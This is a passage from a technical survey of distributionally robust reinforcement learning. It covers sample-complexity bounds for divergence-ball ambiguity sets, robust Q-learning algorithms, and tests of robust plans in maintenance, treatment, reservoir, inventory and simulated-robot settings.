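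### KL: the rarest transition matters

For KL balls, the bounds also depend on x, the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. A KL ball lets nature raise a rare probability by roughly ρ/log(1/x), which hardly shrinks as x falls, while a chi-squared ball allows a rise of only about √(ρx). Under KL, a next state that appears only a few times in the sample can therefore strongly affect the worst-case value.

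Wang's upper bound for ρ up to 1, as a multiple of the ordinary benchmark, is

min{ exp(2ρ/x), 1 + 2√ρ/x, 2/x } + √ρ/(1 − γ)

If ρ is below both x and (1 − γ)², this is a constant, so KL planning needs no more samples than ordinary planning, up to that constant. The lower bound for radii from 1 − γ up to log(1/x) is

max{ 1, ρ exp(ρ)/(1 − γ), ρ²(1 − γ)/x }

Below 1 − γ the best known lower bound is the ordinary benchmark.

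At ρ = log(1/x) the problem reduces to planning for the worst path, so the planner only needs to know which next states are possible. Learning this takes about SA/x samples for any ε. With x = 0.1, 128 rows and at most ten possible next states in each, 97 samples per row are enough to see all of them with probability 95%. The planner should then minimise over the states seen instead of using a ball around the estimated frequencies. If a state's estimated frequency falls below x, that ball excludes the distribution that puts all probability on that state. When ρ is slightly below log(1/x), the worst-case distribution keeps a little probability on the better states, so the exact probabilities matter again. The lower bound there is about 2,300 times the benchmark at γ = 0.99.

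The KL bounds have improved greatly since the earliest ones in Wang's comparison, which contain a factor of exp(1/(1 − γ)), about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues proved the best bound before Wang's, SA/(x(1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is 1/(x(1 − γ)) times the benchmark even when the radius is close to zero.

According to Wang's introduction, the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or (1 − γ)/x, whichever is larger, but the paper's own bounds can differ by more. With γ = 0.99, x = 10⁻⁵ and ρ = 0.01, this maximum is 1,000, but the upper bound is about 20,000 times the benchmark and the lower bound is about equal to it.

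### The three balls at γ = 0.99

The table gives sample counts as multiples of the ordinary benchmark, 10⁶/ε² per row. Where two numbers appear, the first is the lower bound and the second is the upper bound. Each column uses comparable radii.

| Ball (radii) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (0.05, 0.22, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| Chi-squared (0.01, 0.2, 1) | 2 to 11 | 21 to 46 | 101 |
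| KL, x = 0.1 (0.005, 0.1, 0.5) | 1 to 8 | 11 to 39 | 82 to 86 |
| KL, x = 0.001 (0.005, 0.1, 0.5) | 1 to 150 | 11 to 670 | 82 to 1,500 |

At the medium radius and ε = 1, total variation needs about 45,000 samples per row, and chi-squared needs between 21 and 46 million. The lower bounds are proved only for small ε, below about 0.05 for total variation and 0.02 for KL at this discount factor, so the ratios between the counts are more reliable than the counts themselves.

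The planner also needs to know x to use the KL rows, but x is hard to estimate when it is small. A small sample may miss a transition with probability 0.001, in which case the smallest observed frequency is too high and the KL problem looks easier than it is.

### When the actions share a budget

A shared budget per state makes the statistics harder because the best policy may randomise, and there are far more randomised policies than deterministic ones. An earlier analysis covered the space of randomised policies with a grid and obtained a bound proportional to S²A². Li and colleagues study how sensitive the dual is to sampling error instead, and reduce the total to

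SA / (x (1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

for both KL and chi-squared, at every radius. The known lower bound, which covers only chi-squared, is SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) times the smaller of 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ρ. Both grow in proportion to SA, but they disagree widely on the horizon and on x. At γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.2 and x = 0.1 they differ by a factor of 20,000.

Li and colleagues tested the predicted rates on an inventory problem with γ = 0.9. For both divergences, the error fell in proportion to 1/√N. They also tested a family of hard problems with 10 to 1,000 states. For a fixed N, the error divided by the logarithm of SA didn't grow with the number of states.

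Their theorem is also one of the few that state the constants. For 64 states, two actions, x = 0.1, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 4 trillion samples per row, which is too many to be practical. The 1/√N rate is more useful in practice. If a planner solves the problem with N samples and again with 4N, the error should roughly halve, so the change between the two answers indicates how much error is left.

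## Learning the robust plan from samples

A planner who estimates every row before solving the problem may have to store S²A probabilities. Q-learning, the standard alternative, stores one number for each state and action. Q(s, a) estimates the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over the actions. After each observed transition from s to s′, the learner moves Q(s, a) a fraction β of the way towards a target:

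Q(s, a) ← (1 − β) Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Such methods are model-free because the learner never estimates the rows of the transition matrix. Each ordinary target is noisy, but its average is the exact Bellman update, so the noise averages out over many updates. This doesn't hold for robust targets, because their average differs from the exact robust update.

### Why one sampled next state is not enough

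The worst-case expected value over a chi-squared ball of radius ρ is the maximum, over clipping levels, of the mean of the clipped value function minus √ρ times its standard deviation. With a single sampled next state s′, the standard deviation is zero and the formula returns V(s′), so a learner that applies it to single samples gets the ordinary, non-robust plan whatever the radius. The KL formula also returns V(s′) for a single sample.

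A few samples reduce the error but don't eliminate it. At ρ = 0.1, the worst failure probability in the running machine's row is 0.195. If the working state is worth 10 and the failed state 0, the worst-case value is therefore 8.05. The table shows how much the learner's estimate, computed from the observed frequencies in a batch, exceeds 8.05 on average.

| Next states in the batch | Average overestimate |
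|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

The learner overestimates the worst-case value on average, and further updates don't correct this. For fixed dual variables λ and η, the dual function is linear in the nominal row. The worst-case value is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex in the row. By Jensen's inequality, its average over random batches is at least its value for the true row. A bias of 0.23 in every row could add up to about 2.1 in the final values at γ = 0.9.

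### Random batch sizes

A learner with a simulator can use multilevel Monte Carlo to remove the bias in the worst case computed from a batch of samples. The method occasionally draws a large batch and gives it a large weight.

1. Draw one next state and compute W₁ from it.
2. Draw a level n = 0, 1, 2, … with probability ψ(1 − ψ)ⁿ.
3. Draw 2ⁿ⁺¹ next states. Compute W from the whole batch and from each half of it.
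4. Subtract the average of the two half-batch values from the whole-batch value, divide by the probability of level n, and add W₁.

On average, the difference in step 4 equals the change in the expected estimate when the batch size doubles from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹. Dividing by the probability of drawing level n cancels that probability in the expectation, so the expected corrections add up to the total change from a batch of one to an infinite batch.

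The expected batch size is finite only if ψ is above ½. Where W is a smooth function of the frequencies, the differences shrink like 1/2ⁿ, and the variance is finite if ψ is below ¾. At ψ = 5/8, the batch in step 3 has five next states on average. With total variation, W has corners, where the differences shrink more slowly.

Yang and colleagues credit the first robust Q-learning algorithm of this kind to Liu and others in 2022, but object that it must solve the worst-case problem exactly for each batch. For chi-squared balls, sorting gives the exact solution with little computation. The bigger restriction is that the algorithm must sample repeatedly from the same state and action, which a learner can't do if it has only a record of a running system.

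Wang reports that for KL sets, model-free methods generally need more samples than model-based ones, although in ordinary planning Q-learning-type methods match the best possible sample count. Wang expects the newer model-based analysis to carry over to model-free methods and perhaps reduce the number of samples they need.

### Tracking the averages on a faster clock

A learner who sees one transition at a time can keep running averages and apply the square root to those. Liang and colleagues proposed this in 2024. For the chi-squared ball, let c = √(1 + ρ) and let x = (α − V(s′))₊ be the observed shortfall below the clipping level α. Each state and action has its own α and two running averages, m₁ and m₂, and the updates are

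m₁ ← m₁ + a (x − m₁)

m₂ ← m₂ + a (x² − m₂)

α ← α + b (1 − c m₁/√m₂)

Q ← Q + β [ r + γ(α − c√m₂) − Q ]

The step size a is much larger than b, which is much larger than β, so the averages settle before α moves much, and α settles before Q does.

The ratio m₁/√m₂ is undefined when α equals the lowest next-state value, where it becomes 0/0. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, who analyse how fast chi-squared Q-learning converges on a single trajectory, show that the slope of the shortfall form jumps as α passes this value. In a row with only one possible next state, such as the machine's repair row, the best α is this value. The convergence proof by Liang and colleagues assumes a smoothness that such rows can violate. It also covers only the limit of infinitely many updates, so it gives no estimate of how long learning takes.

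### Fixing the price of divergence

The square root appeared only when the derivation eliminated λ. Before that step, the dual function is

α − λ(1 + ρ) − E_q[ (α − v)₊² ] / (4λ)

and the average enters it linearly, so one next state gives unbiased slopes for both α and λ. However, the slope in λ contains x²/(4λ²), which grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so a single update can throw the estimates far off.

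Yang and colleagues avoid this by fixing λ, so that a penalty on the divergence replaces the radius. For chi-squared, the updates are

α ← α + a [ 1 − x/(2λ) ]

Q ← (1 − β) Q + β [ r + γ( α − λ − x²/(4λ) ) ]

With a simulator, the learner takes many steps on α for each state and action before each step on Q, sampling a new next state each time.

Yang and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of starting states, the constrained problem with radius ρ has the same optimal value as the penalised problem for some λ, and that each λ likewise has a matching ρ. As λ grows from zero, the penalised value rises from the value of the worst path the nominal model allows to the nominal value, passing the constrained value on the way.

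The constrained and penalized problems match only in value. For the machine at ρ = 0.1, λ ≈ 6.05 gives the constrained value of 55.2, but nature picks a failure probability of 0.29 instead of 0.195. A confidence region gives a radius but doesn't determine λ, because the divergence nature chooses for a given λ depends on the next-state values. When clipping has no effect, the divergence in each row is the variance of those values divided by 4λ². Rows with more variable values therefore get a larger effective radius, and multiplying all rewards by ten requires a λ ten times as large to keep the radii the same.

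The penalised value isn't a floor either. At λ = 12.1, the price that the constrained problem itself puts on the running row's radius, running has a penalised value of 64.5. A planner can still recover a floor. If every true row is within ρ of its nominal row, the penalties add at most λργ/(1 − γ) to the true expected reward, so

true value ≥ penalised value − λργ/(1 − γ)

For the machine this gives 64.5 − 10.9 = 53.6, a little below the exact robust value.

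For chi-squared penalties, Yang and colleagues prove that the simulator version needs a number of samples that grows like 1/ε⁴. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many samples, compared with four times for a model-based plan. Their second algorithm learns from a single trajectory and, after each transition, updates α and Q only for the visited state and action. Its error bound falls like t^(−1/3) after t transitions but has the cube of the smallest visit frequency in the denominator. With 128 rows visited equally often, that factor multiplies the required number of transitions by 128⁹, or about 10¹⁹, so the bound is not useful for choosing a run length in practice.

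The researchers ran their experiments on a chain of ten states with two actions and γ = 0.9, using 100 random seeds. With a simulator, the error was lower when the learner took 100 steps on α per update instead of 10. The learner did badly with small penalties such as λ = 0.5, which the researchers attribute to the factor 1/λ in the steps. On a single trajectory, learning worked best when the data-collecting policy chose the two actions equally often, and got worse when one action became rare.

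### Chi-squared Q-learning from one trajectory

Mandal and colleagues keep the constraint and the radius. They rewrite the square root as a minimum,

√z = min over u > 0 of z/(2u) + u/2

which turns the worst case into

max over α and u > 0 of α − (c/2) ( E_q[ (α − v)₊² ] / u + u )

The new variable u = 2cλ is a rescaling of λ. In the example row at ρ = 0.2, the best λ is 3.75, so u = 8.22, and the formula returns 6 at α = 15. A wrong u gives a result below this true worst case, such as 5.83 at u = 10.

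Requiring u to stay above a small floor ℓ keeps the slopes bounded. The floor lowers the worst case by at most cℓ/2, which is 0.055 for ℓ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2.

The method is meant for problems too large for a table. The learner describes each state and action by a list of features and represents Q and α as weighted sums of them. It represents u as ℓ plus a quadratic expression that can't be negative. The learning runs in blocks along one trajectory that never restarts:

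1. Freeze the current Q, and compute V from it.
2. Use N transitions to adjust the weights for α and u by gradient steps, then average the weights over those steps.
3. Use K further transitions to fit a new Q to the targets that these averages give.
4. Start the next block with the new Q.

Fitting to features can undo the contraction that makes value iteration converge, so the algorithm keeps the target fixed within each block. Each fit is then an ordinary regression. Across blocks, the proof uses the contraction of the exact robust operator and treats the imperfect fit as an added error. Earlier results had to assume that the operator still contracts after the fit, which restricted the discount factor or the ambiguity set.

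The theorem holds for every γ below 1, under several assumptions:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, with bounded rewards.
- The data-collecting policy visits every state and action, and the trajectory forgets its starting point geometrically fast.
- No feature for Q is redundant, given how often the trajectory visits each state and action.

The expected error in Q is then at most the initial error times γ raised to the number of blocks, plus 1/(1 − γ) times the errors made within each block. These include errors from sampling, from the floor ℓ on u and from the limits of the features. If the features are good enough for an accuracy ε, a trajectory of order 1/ε⁶ is sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. The sixth power comes from the floor, because the error in step 2 is of order 1/(ℓ²√N) and ℓ has to shrink in proportion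 to ε, which forces N to grow like 1/ε⁶.

Mandal and colleagues tested a tabular version on a small grid with a cliff. The agent nominally slips with probability 0.1, and the chi-squared radius of 0.1 allows slip probabilities up to 0.195. After six million transitions, floors of 0.1 and 0.3 gave smaller errors than a floor of 1, and the learned policy stayed away from the cliff. Ordinary Q-learning did better near the nominal slip probability, but the robust learner came closer to the exact robust plan when slips were more likely.

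Their second test used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, to swing up a pendulum whose motor reverses its torque with probability 0.1. The radius of 0.25 allows reversal probabilities up to 0.25. The robust and ordinary learners continued from the same 150,000 training steps, and the researchers evaluated ten random seeds with 100 episodes each. At a reversal probability of 0.25, the two robust versions scored 129 points (95% interval 95 to 164) and 125 points (86 to 165) more than the ordinary one. Without reversals, the differences were small. The test suits the method because a higher reversal probability only reweights outcomes that the nominal model already contains.

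The theory for tabular problems is still developing. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies both learners that update every state-action pair in each round and learners that update only the pair they visit.

### Balls around a learned model of continuous dynamics

In a continuous state space, the learner almost never sees the same state twice, so it can't keep a separate α for each one. Instead, it can fit α as a function of state and action, as Mandal and colleagues do, or first learn a compact model of the dynamics.

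Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023) take the second approach in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*. They assume that the next state is an unknown smooth function of state and action plus Gaussian noise. The learner fits the function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives an uncertainty estimate at every point, and always queries the simulator where that uncertainty is largest. It then places a ball around the Gaussian next-state distribution. The dual still applies because it requires only averages under that distribution.

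Their sample bounds don't depend on the number of states. For accuracy ε, the leading terms grow like 1/ε² for KL and total variation and 1/ε⁴ for chi-squared. The KL bound also grows exponentially with the effective horizon. All three bounds go to infinity as the radius of the ambiguity set shrinks to zero. This is probably an artifact of the proofs, because the problem becomes ordinary planning in that limit.

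A ball around a Gaussian covers shifts in the mean next state up to a fixed number of noise standard deviations. If the true dynamics shift the mean by k standard deviations, the KL divergence is k²/2 and the chi-squared divergence is exp(k²) − 1. A radius of 0.2 therefore covers a shift of 0.63 standard deviations for KL and 0.43 for chi-squared. If the simulator has little noise, the dynamics of a pendulum only slightly longer than the simulated one can fall outside the ball.

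Ramesh and colleagues compute the policy with Robust Fitted Q-Iteration, a 2022 method by Panaganti and others. The learner alternates between fitting the dual variable as one function over the whole data set and fitting Q with that function held fixed. Fitting one function replaces a separate search for every row. The learner generates the training data from the learned model, so it uses the simulator only to learn that model. The table compares its number of simulator interactions with that of the same robust method trained directly on the simulator.

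| Task | State dimensions | With a learned model | Directly on the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 1.01 million |
| Cartpole | 4 | 150 | 225 million |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 8 | 2,000 | 2 million |

The researchers then changed the pendulum's length, the force on the cart and the stiffness of the arm's joints, and averaged the results over 20 episodes. The two robust versions performed about equally well, and the version with the learned model generally beat the non-robust methods as the changes grew. The clearest result is the reduction in simulator interactions, which comes from the learned model and not from the ball around it, since the non-robust method trained on that model needed equally few.

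### Learning by acting in the nominal environment

Some learners must find the robust plan by acting in the nominal environment for K episodes of H steps each, without a simulator to query at will or an existing data set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* and the two papers below measure success by robust regret, the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy used, summed over episodes. Rewards earned during training don't enter this regret directly.

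Learning is difficult because the worst case may depend on states the learner rarely sees. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures this difficulty with the supremal visitation ratio C, the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and states, of the probability of being in a state under the worst-case model to that under the nominal model.

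Consider a single rare state with nominal probability x. After K episodes, the learner has visited it about Kx times, so its choice of action there is off by about 1/√(Kx). The expected loss in the worst case is this error times the worst-case probability of the state:

- For chi-squared, the probability is at most x + √(ρx), so the loss is at most about (√x + √ρ)/√K, however rare the state is.
- For total variation, the probability is x + ρ, and the loss grows without limit as x shrinks.
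- For KL, the probability falls only slowly as x shrinks, so the loss also grows without limit.

Earlier work on total variation therefore assumed that the model has fail-states, which earn no reward and lead only to one another. Nature then always moves probability to these states, where decisions have no effect, so no other state becomes more likely than under the nominal model.

He and colleagues drop this condition and assume instead that C isn't too large. Their algorithm, ORBIT, re-estimates the rows before each episode, solves the robust problem and adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. The learner therefore plans for the worst transitions in the ambiguity set but still has a reason to explore. The bonus shrinks like 1/√n after n tries. ORBIT's regret grows like √(CK), and no method can improve on this dependence on C and K. For KL sets they also assume that every positive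 transition probability exceeds some minimum.

They show that C can be exponentially large in the number of actions, but their chi-squared example needs an extreme radius, about 511 with five actions, compared with ½ for total variation.

Ghosh and colleagues go further for chi-squared sets and state a regret bound of order √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK) with no condition on C. The factor 1 + ρ agrees with the calculation for a single rare state, but the bound can't hold for long horizons. Suppose that at each step the system stays on a path with probability 5/6 and otherwise leaves it for a final reward of 1. At the end of the path, one of two actions gives a reward of ½ and the other gives 0, and the learner doesn't know which. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.2 lets nature keep the system on the path with certainty, so the robust value depends entirely on that last choice. In the nominal environment, the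 learner reaches the end of a 100-step path about once in 83 million episodes. Until then it can only guess, losing ¼ per episode on average. The number of episodes needed grows like 1.2 to the power of the horizon, but the stated bound grows only polynomially.

The algorithm may still work well on problems without such paths. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on a betting game and on Frozen Lake, a grid with slippery ice and holes, with horizons of 40 and 80 steps. Over ten runs, it had lower robust regret than ORBIT and a standard non-robust learner. In experiments by He and colleagues on a three-step problem with six states and ten actions, the learned policy fell further behind the best one as C rose with the number of episodes held fixed.

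A planner can estimate the ratio for a particular policy by computing how often the policy visits each state under the nominal and worst-case models. At ρ = 0.1, always running the machine leaves it failed in 9.1% of periods under the nominal model and 16.3% under the worst case. The ratio is about 1.8, so the planner sees enough failures in ordinary operation to learn from them.

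## Testing whether the robust plan is worth its cost

A robust plan takes more computing than an ordinary one and earns less reward if the nominal model is right. The extra computing is usually the smaller drawback. In Iyengar's tests of value iteration on random problems with 500 states and ten actions, chi-squared sets raised the running time from about 4.7 seconds to between 8 and 9. The lost reward can matter much more, but the planner can measure it before using the plan.

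### A test in four settings

The planner solves the problem at several radii, from zero, which gives the ordinary plan, up to the radius beyond which the plan stops changing. The planner then fixes each plan and computes its value in four settings:

1. The nominal model.
2. The worst model in the ambiguity set, at every radius on the list and not only the one used to make the plan.
3. Particular models outside the set, such as one fitted to another site's records or one with a failure that the nominal model excludes.
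4. Held-out data or the real system.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) plots two gaps against the radius. The nominal gap is the extra cost of the robust plan under the nominal model, and the worst-case gap is the extra worst-case cost of the ordinary plan. In its control problems, which use KL and Wasserstein sets, the worst-case gap grows with the radius while the nominal gap stays small.

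Robust planning does less well in the machine example. The robust plan switches from always running the machine to always maintaining it when the chi-squared radius reaches about 0.166.

| Setting | Always run | Always maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model, failure probability 0.1 | 75.2 | 50 |
| Worst model in the ball of radius 0.1 | 55.2 | 50 |
| Worst model in the ball of radius 0.2 | 47.8 | 50 |
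| Outside both balls: running machines fail with probability 0.3 | 36.2 | 50 |
| Outside both balls: maintained machines fail with probability 0.05 | 75.2 | 39.2 |

A planner who chooses a radius of 0.2 gives up 25.2 under the nominal model to gain 2.2 in the worst case. The gain reaches 13.8 if running machines fail more often than the ball allows. If maintenance sometimes fails, the cautious plan does worse than the nominal plan.

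By definition, the robust plan has the highest worst-case value over the planner's ambiguity set, and the ordinary plan has the highest value on the nominal model. In these two comparisons, only the size of the difference is informative. Either plan can do better on models outside the set or on held-out data, so those tests give better evidence for choosing between them.

A random split of the data tests only for sampling error, because both parts come from the same system over the same period. Holding out the latest months or a whole site also tests for change over time or between sites. The planner should evaluate both plans on the held-out data, rather than compare the robust plan's result with the value that ordinary planning computed for its own plan. Ramani cites a proof that, at every sample size, the cost computed by ordinary planning is on average lower than the cost its plan then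 incurs.

A trial on the real system needs enough units to distinguish a difference between the plans from chance. If machines fail with probability 0.25, running is worth 5.1 less than maintaining, but the discounted total from one running machine has a standard deviation of about 20. The difference reaches twice its standard error with about 60 machines. In a simulator, the planner can reduce this noise by giving both plans the same random events.

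### Iyengar's stopping experiments

Iyengar ran an early version of the comparison on optimal stopping problems. In each period, the planner either stops and collects a reward that depends on the state, or continues at a cost while the state changes at random. Two problems had 100 states and 10 periods, and a third had 200 states and 20 periods. Iyengar drew the transition matrix and the rewards at random, simulated one path of a million steps for the smaller problems and four million for the larger one, and estimated the matrix from that path. Iyengar then built KL balls around the estimated rows at confidence levels from 5% to 95%.

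At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one on the estimated model, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar found that the two policies differed in only a few states and described the experiments as preliminary.

The ambiguity sets were small. With 100 states, the path visits each state about 10,000 times on average. This gives a KL radius of about 0.006, so the worst case can shift at most about 0.06 of the probability in a row of the transition matrix. A 15% loss is a lot to give up for protection against errors of that size.

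The experiments don't show whether the protection was worth this loss, because the winner of each comparison was known in advance. Iyengar had the matrix that generated the data, but neither ratio uses it. Evaluating both policies under that matrix would have shown which one did better in the true system.

The ratio of 2.5 also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. The planner collects exactly one final reward in these problems, so adding 100 to every final reward changes no decision. But if the worst-case values were 5 and 2, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 105/102, or about 1.03. Adding 100 doesn't change the differences in value.

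The printed recursion for the ordinary policy's worst case also needs correcting before anyone repeats the test. It takes the better of stopping and continuing in each state, which recomputes the robust value, so the ratio would always be 1. The correct recursion keeps the ordinary policy's action in each state and takes the worst case only over the transition probabilities.

### Treatment, water storage and inventory

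Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, tested robust policies for treating prostate cancer in a simulator. The drug kills sensitive tumour cells but not resistant ones. Pausing it lets the sensitive cells recover and crowd out the resistant ones. AT50, the rule from a pilot clinical trial, pauses the drug when PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, falls below half its starting value and resumes it when PSA returns to the starting value.

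The simulator has two uncertain parameters, one for competition between cells and one for cell growth, fitted to the records of 32 patients. The ambiguity set consists of mixtures of 32 variants of these parameters, rather than a divergence ball. Its radius is the expected share of months in which nature picks the variant. The table gives the average number of months without progression for 1,000 simulated patients over 65 months. The robust policy in the table was trained at radius 0.25.

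| Setting | Ordinary learned policy | Robust learned policy | AT50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 50.4 | 48.8 | 29.6 |
| Variants used in training, radius 0.25 | 39.1 | 46.6 | 17.9 |
| Held-out variants, radius 0.25 | 39.3 | 46.9 | 18.8 |
| Held-out variants, radius 1 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 12.1 |
| Errors of up to about 20% in measured PSA | 33.0 | 38.7 | 16.5 |

The robust policy gives up 1.6 months under the nominal model and gains 7.6 months on held-out variants at radius 0.25. At most 1.7% of patients did more than three months worse under the robust policy than under continuous treatment, while for the ordinary policy this share rose from 8.9% to 29.1% as nature gained control of the training variants.

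Planning for the worst may explain little of the gain. When the parameters varied at random each month, with no adversary, the robust policy already did 7.6 months better than the ordinary one. Training on varied parameters alone might therefore have given most of the benefit. The held-out variants also come from the same distribution as the training variants, so they are only a mild test of how the policy handles unexpected conditions.

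Single treatment decisions show a similar trade-off. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (2025) compares five radii for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, on 1,000 test results per policy. At the smallest radius, the average outcome was close to that of the non-robust policy. Most of the robust policies did better in the bad percentiles, and all had less variable results, but a very large radius made the policy too cautious.

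*InFlow* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026), an energy storage study, plans weekly releases from a synthetic reservoir with seasonal inflow. It uses a KL penalty instead of a fixed radius and simulates 3,000 independent inflow paths. The table shows the change in yearly cost relative to the plan without a penalty.

| Robustness and inflow | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth of years |
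|---|---|---|
| Moderate, inflow as modelled | +0.2% | −4.2% |
| Strong, inflow as modelled | +4.6% | −11.2% |
| Moderate, dry-season inflow 40% lower | −1.2% | −4.0% |
| Strong, dry-season inflow 40% lower | −0.4% | −11.5% |

The −0.4% is too small to distinguish from zero. The moderate setting gives more than a third of the strong setting's protection in bad years for about a twentieth of its average cost, so testing only the strong setting would have made robustness look more expensive than it has to be. The robust plans assign a higher value to stored water, mainly in the weeks before the drought, when there is still time to save it.

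Leng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control*, plan battery stocks for stations where electric vehicles swap empty batteries for full ones. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution of the next demand whose mean equals the latest observed demand. In their experiments, the robust policy was competitive when demand was highly variable and the demand history was short. Its advantage shrank when demand was more predictable, or when the latest demand predicted the next one less well.

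### Simulated robots

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust and six standard learning algorithms under 220 changes to simulated control tasks, such as different gravity, friction or motor strength. Each result comes from five training runs with 20 test episodes each. On a scale where fixed reference scores for each task define 0 and 100, the robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of change and by 5.1 at the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

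Much of a robust method's lead over standard methods can come from the underlying learner rather than from the robustness. One family of robust methods for fixed datasets scored 7.6 points above the average standard method. Only one member of that family had a matching non-robust version, and it scored 0.1 points below that version (95% interval −2.7 to 2.1). Robust methods that could keep interacting with the simulator scored 5.5 to 6.6 points above their own non-robust versions. A planner should therefore compare a robust method with its own non-robust version.

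Few of these methods plan over a divergence ball; most train against adversaries, randomised physics or learned models. Robust Fitted Q-Iteration uses a worst-case Bellman update, but it has no matching standard version in the benchmark, so Chen and colleagues leave it out of the paired comparison. In the *DR-SAC* (2025) experiments, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration did badly on a pendulum task even in the nominal environment, and it did worse than its non-robust counterpart on a lunar landing task with changed engine power and wind.

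The pole-balancing experiments in *DR-SAC* first train every method to the same average reward in the nominal environment, so differences under perturbation can't come from one method having learned the basic task better.

In small simulated problems, robust policies tend to beat ordinary ones only when the environment changes a lot. On a three-step problem, He and colleagues found that all their robust policies beat the ordinary one once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares policies trained with total variation, KL and chi-squared sets and also finds that all of them beat the ordinary policy at large perturbations. It suggests training a policy for each divergence and comparing them in test environments.

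On the robot benchmark, by contrast, the robust methods' lead shrinks as the changes grow. This is probably because the small problems change the same probabilities that the ambiguity set covers, while a robot can face changes its training did not prepare it for. When Chen and colleagues combined several kinds of change, the strongest robust methods fell below half their nominal scores.

Readers should also check how a paper defines robust performance. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines "robust return" as the average return under sensor, motor and physics perturbations absent from training. This is a good test of a plan, but an average does not guarantee a minimum return.

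### Diagnosing a plan that fails

If the radius is too large, the plan avoids every uncertain action. One sign of this is that the plan and its value stay the same over a wide range of radii, as they do for the plan of always maintaining at every radius above 0.166. Another sign is that the worst-case next value in most rows equals the lowest next-state value.

A moderate radius can have the same effect in a long problem, because a rectangular set lets every row take its worst case at the same time. If a planner estimates ten failure probabilities from separate data, the chance that all ten exceed their upper 97.5% limits is about one in 10¹⁶. The planner can detect this problem by drawing complete models from a posterior distribution and computing the plan's value under each one. If the plan's worst-case value over the set is far below nearly all of these values, the set combines errors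 that would hardly ever occur together.

A cautious policy can also repeat a bad decision. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses intervals for the unknown probabilities to study how simulated sepsis patients would have fared under different treatment. For a patient whose recorded course was almost catastrophic, the robust policy followed the recorded treatment because it could not guarantee a better result. The less cautious comparison policy also followed the recorded treatment.

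If the robust plan takes the same action as the ordinary plan in every state, the radius may be too small, or the ordinary plan may already withstand every plausible error. To find out which, the planner can raise the radius until the robust plan changes, then check whether the worst-case model at that radius is plausible. For the machine, that model has a failure probability of 0.222. If engineers consider that possible, the original radius was too small to show that the choice of plan matters.

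A plan can pass every test inside a chi-squared or KL ball and still fail because of an event to which the nominal model gives zero probability. A held-out transition with nominal probability zero is evidence of this problem. The planning data can also be used to estimate the risk, because the share of observations whose next state appears exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will have a next state not yet seen. If three next states appear once each in 100 observations of a row, that probability is about 3%.

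Changing the radius of the ambiguity set can't correct a wrong state description. Suppose a machine never fails on its first run after maintenance or repair and fails with probability 0.25 on every later run. If it is always run, it fails in 20% of its runs. From this record, a planner with only the states "working" and "failed" values running at 54.2 and maintaining at 50. Alternating the two is worth 76.3 for a freshly maintained machine, but a plan that takes one fixed action in the working state can't alternate. The planner can detect the problem by sorting the records by something outside the state, here the number of runs since maintenance or repair, and seeing that failure rates differ.

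Errors in what the planner observes belong to the same group. Xie and colleagues trained a separate policy for errors in PSA. Under those errors, it reached 44.5 months, compared with 38.7 for the policy robust to changes in the transitions. In the reservoir model of Affognon and colleagues, having to choose the release before seeing the week's inflow raised the average cost by 5.8%, while strong robustness raised it by 4.6%.

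A wrong reward becomes apparent when a plan scores well but people judge its results to be bad. If the cancer simulator counts progression only when the tumour grows during treatment, a rule that withholds the drug whenever it is allowed to scores 53.8 months, as much as the learned policy. Chen and colleagues report two robot policies that each opened a drawer in 99.6% of trials, but one kept the strain on the arm's joints within its limit in 84% of trials and the other in none.

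### Likelihood and learning

Critics of worst-case planning object that it ignores how likely each model is. With two failures in 20 runs, the 95% confidence region has a radius of 0.192, so the robust plan is maintenance, worth 50. A Bayesian planner with a uniform prior assigns a probability of only about 12% to failure probabilities above 2/9, where maintenance is better. For this planner, running has an expected value of about 68, so the robust plan gives up about 18 units.

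A planner without a prior can work out how likely the bad model must be for maintenance to be better on average. If the failure probability is either 0.1 or 0.3, the probability that it is 0.3 must be above about 65%. The argument for choosing by the average is strong for an owner of many types of machine, who can average gains and losses over all of them. It is weaker when the planner has no basis for a prior, or when a result below some floor would be unacceptable.

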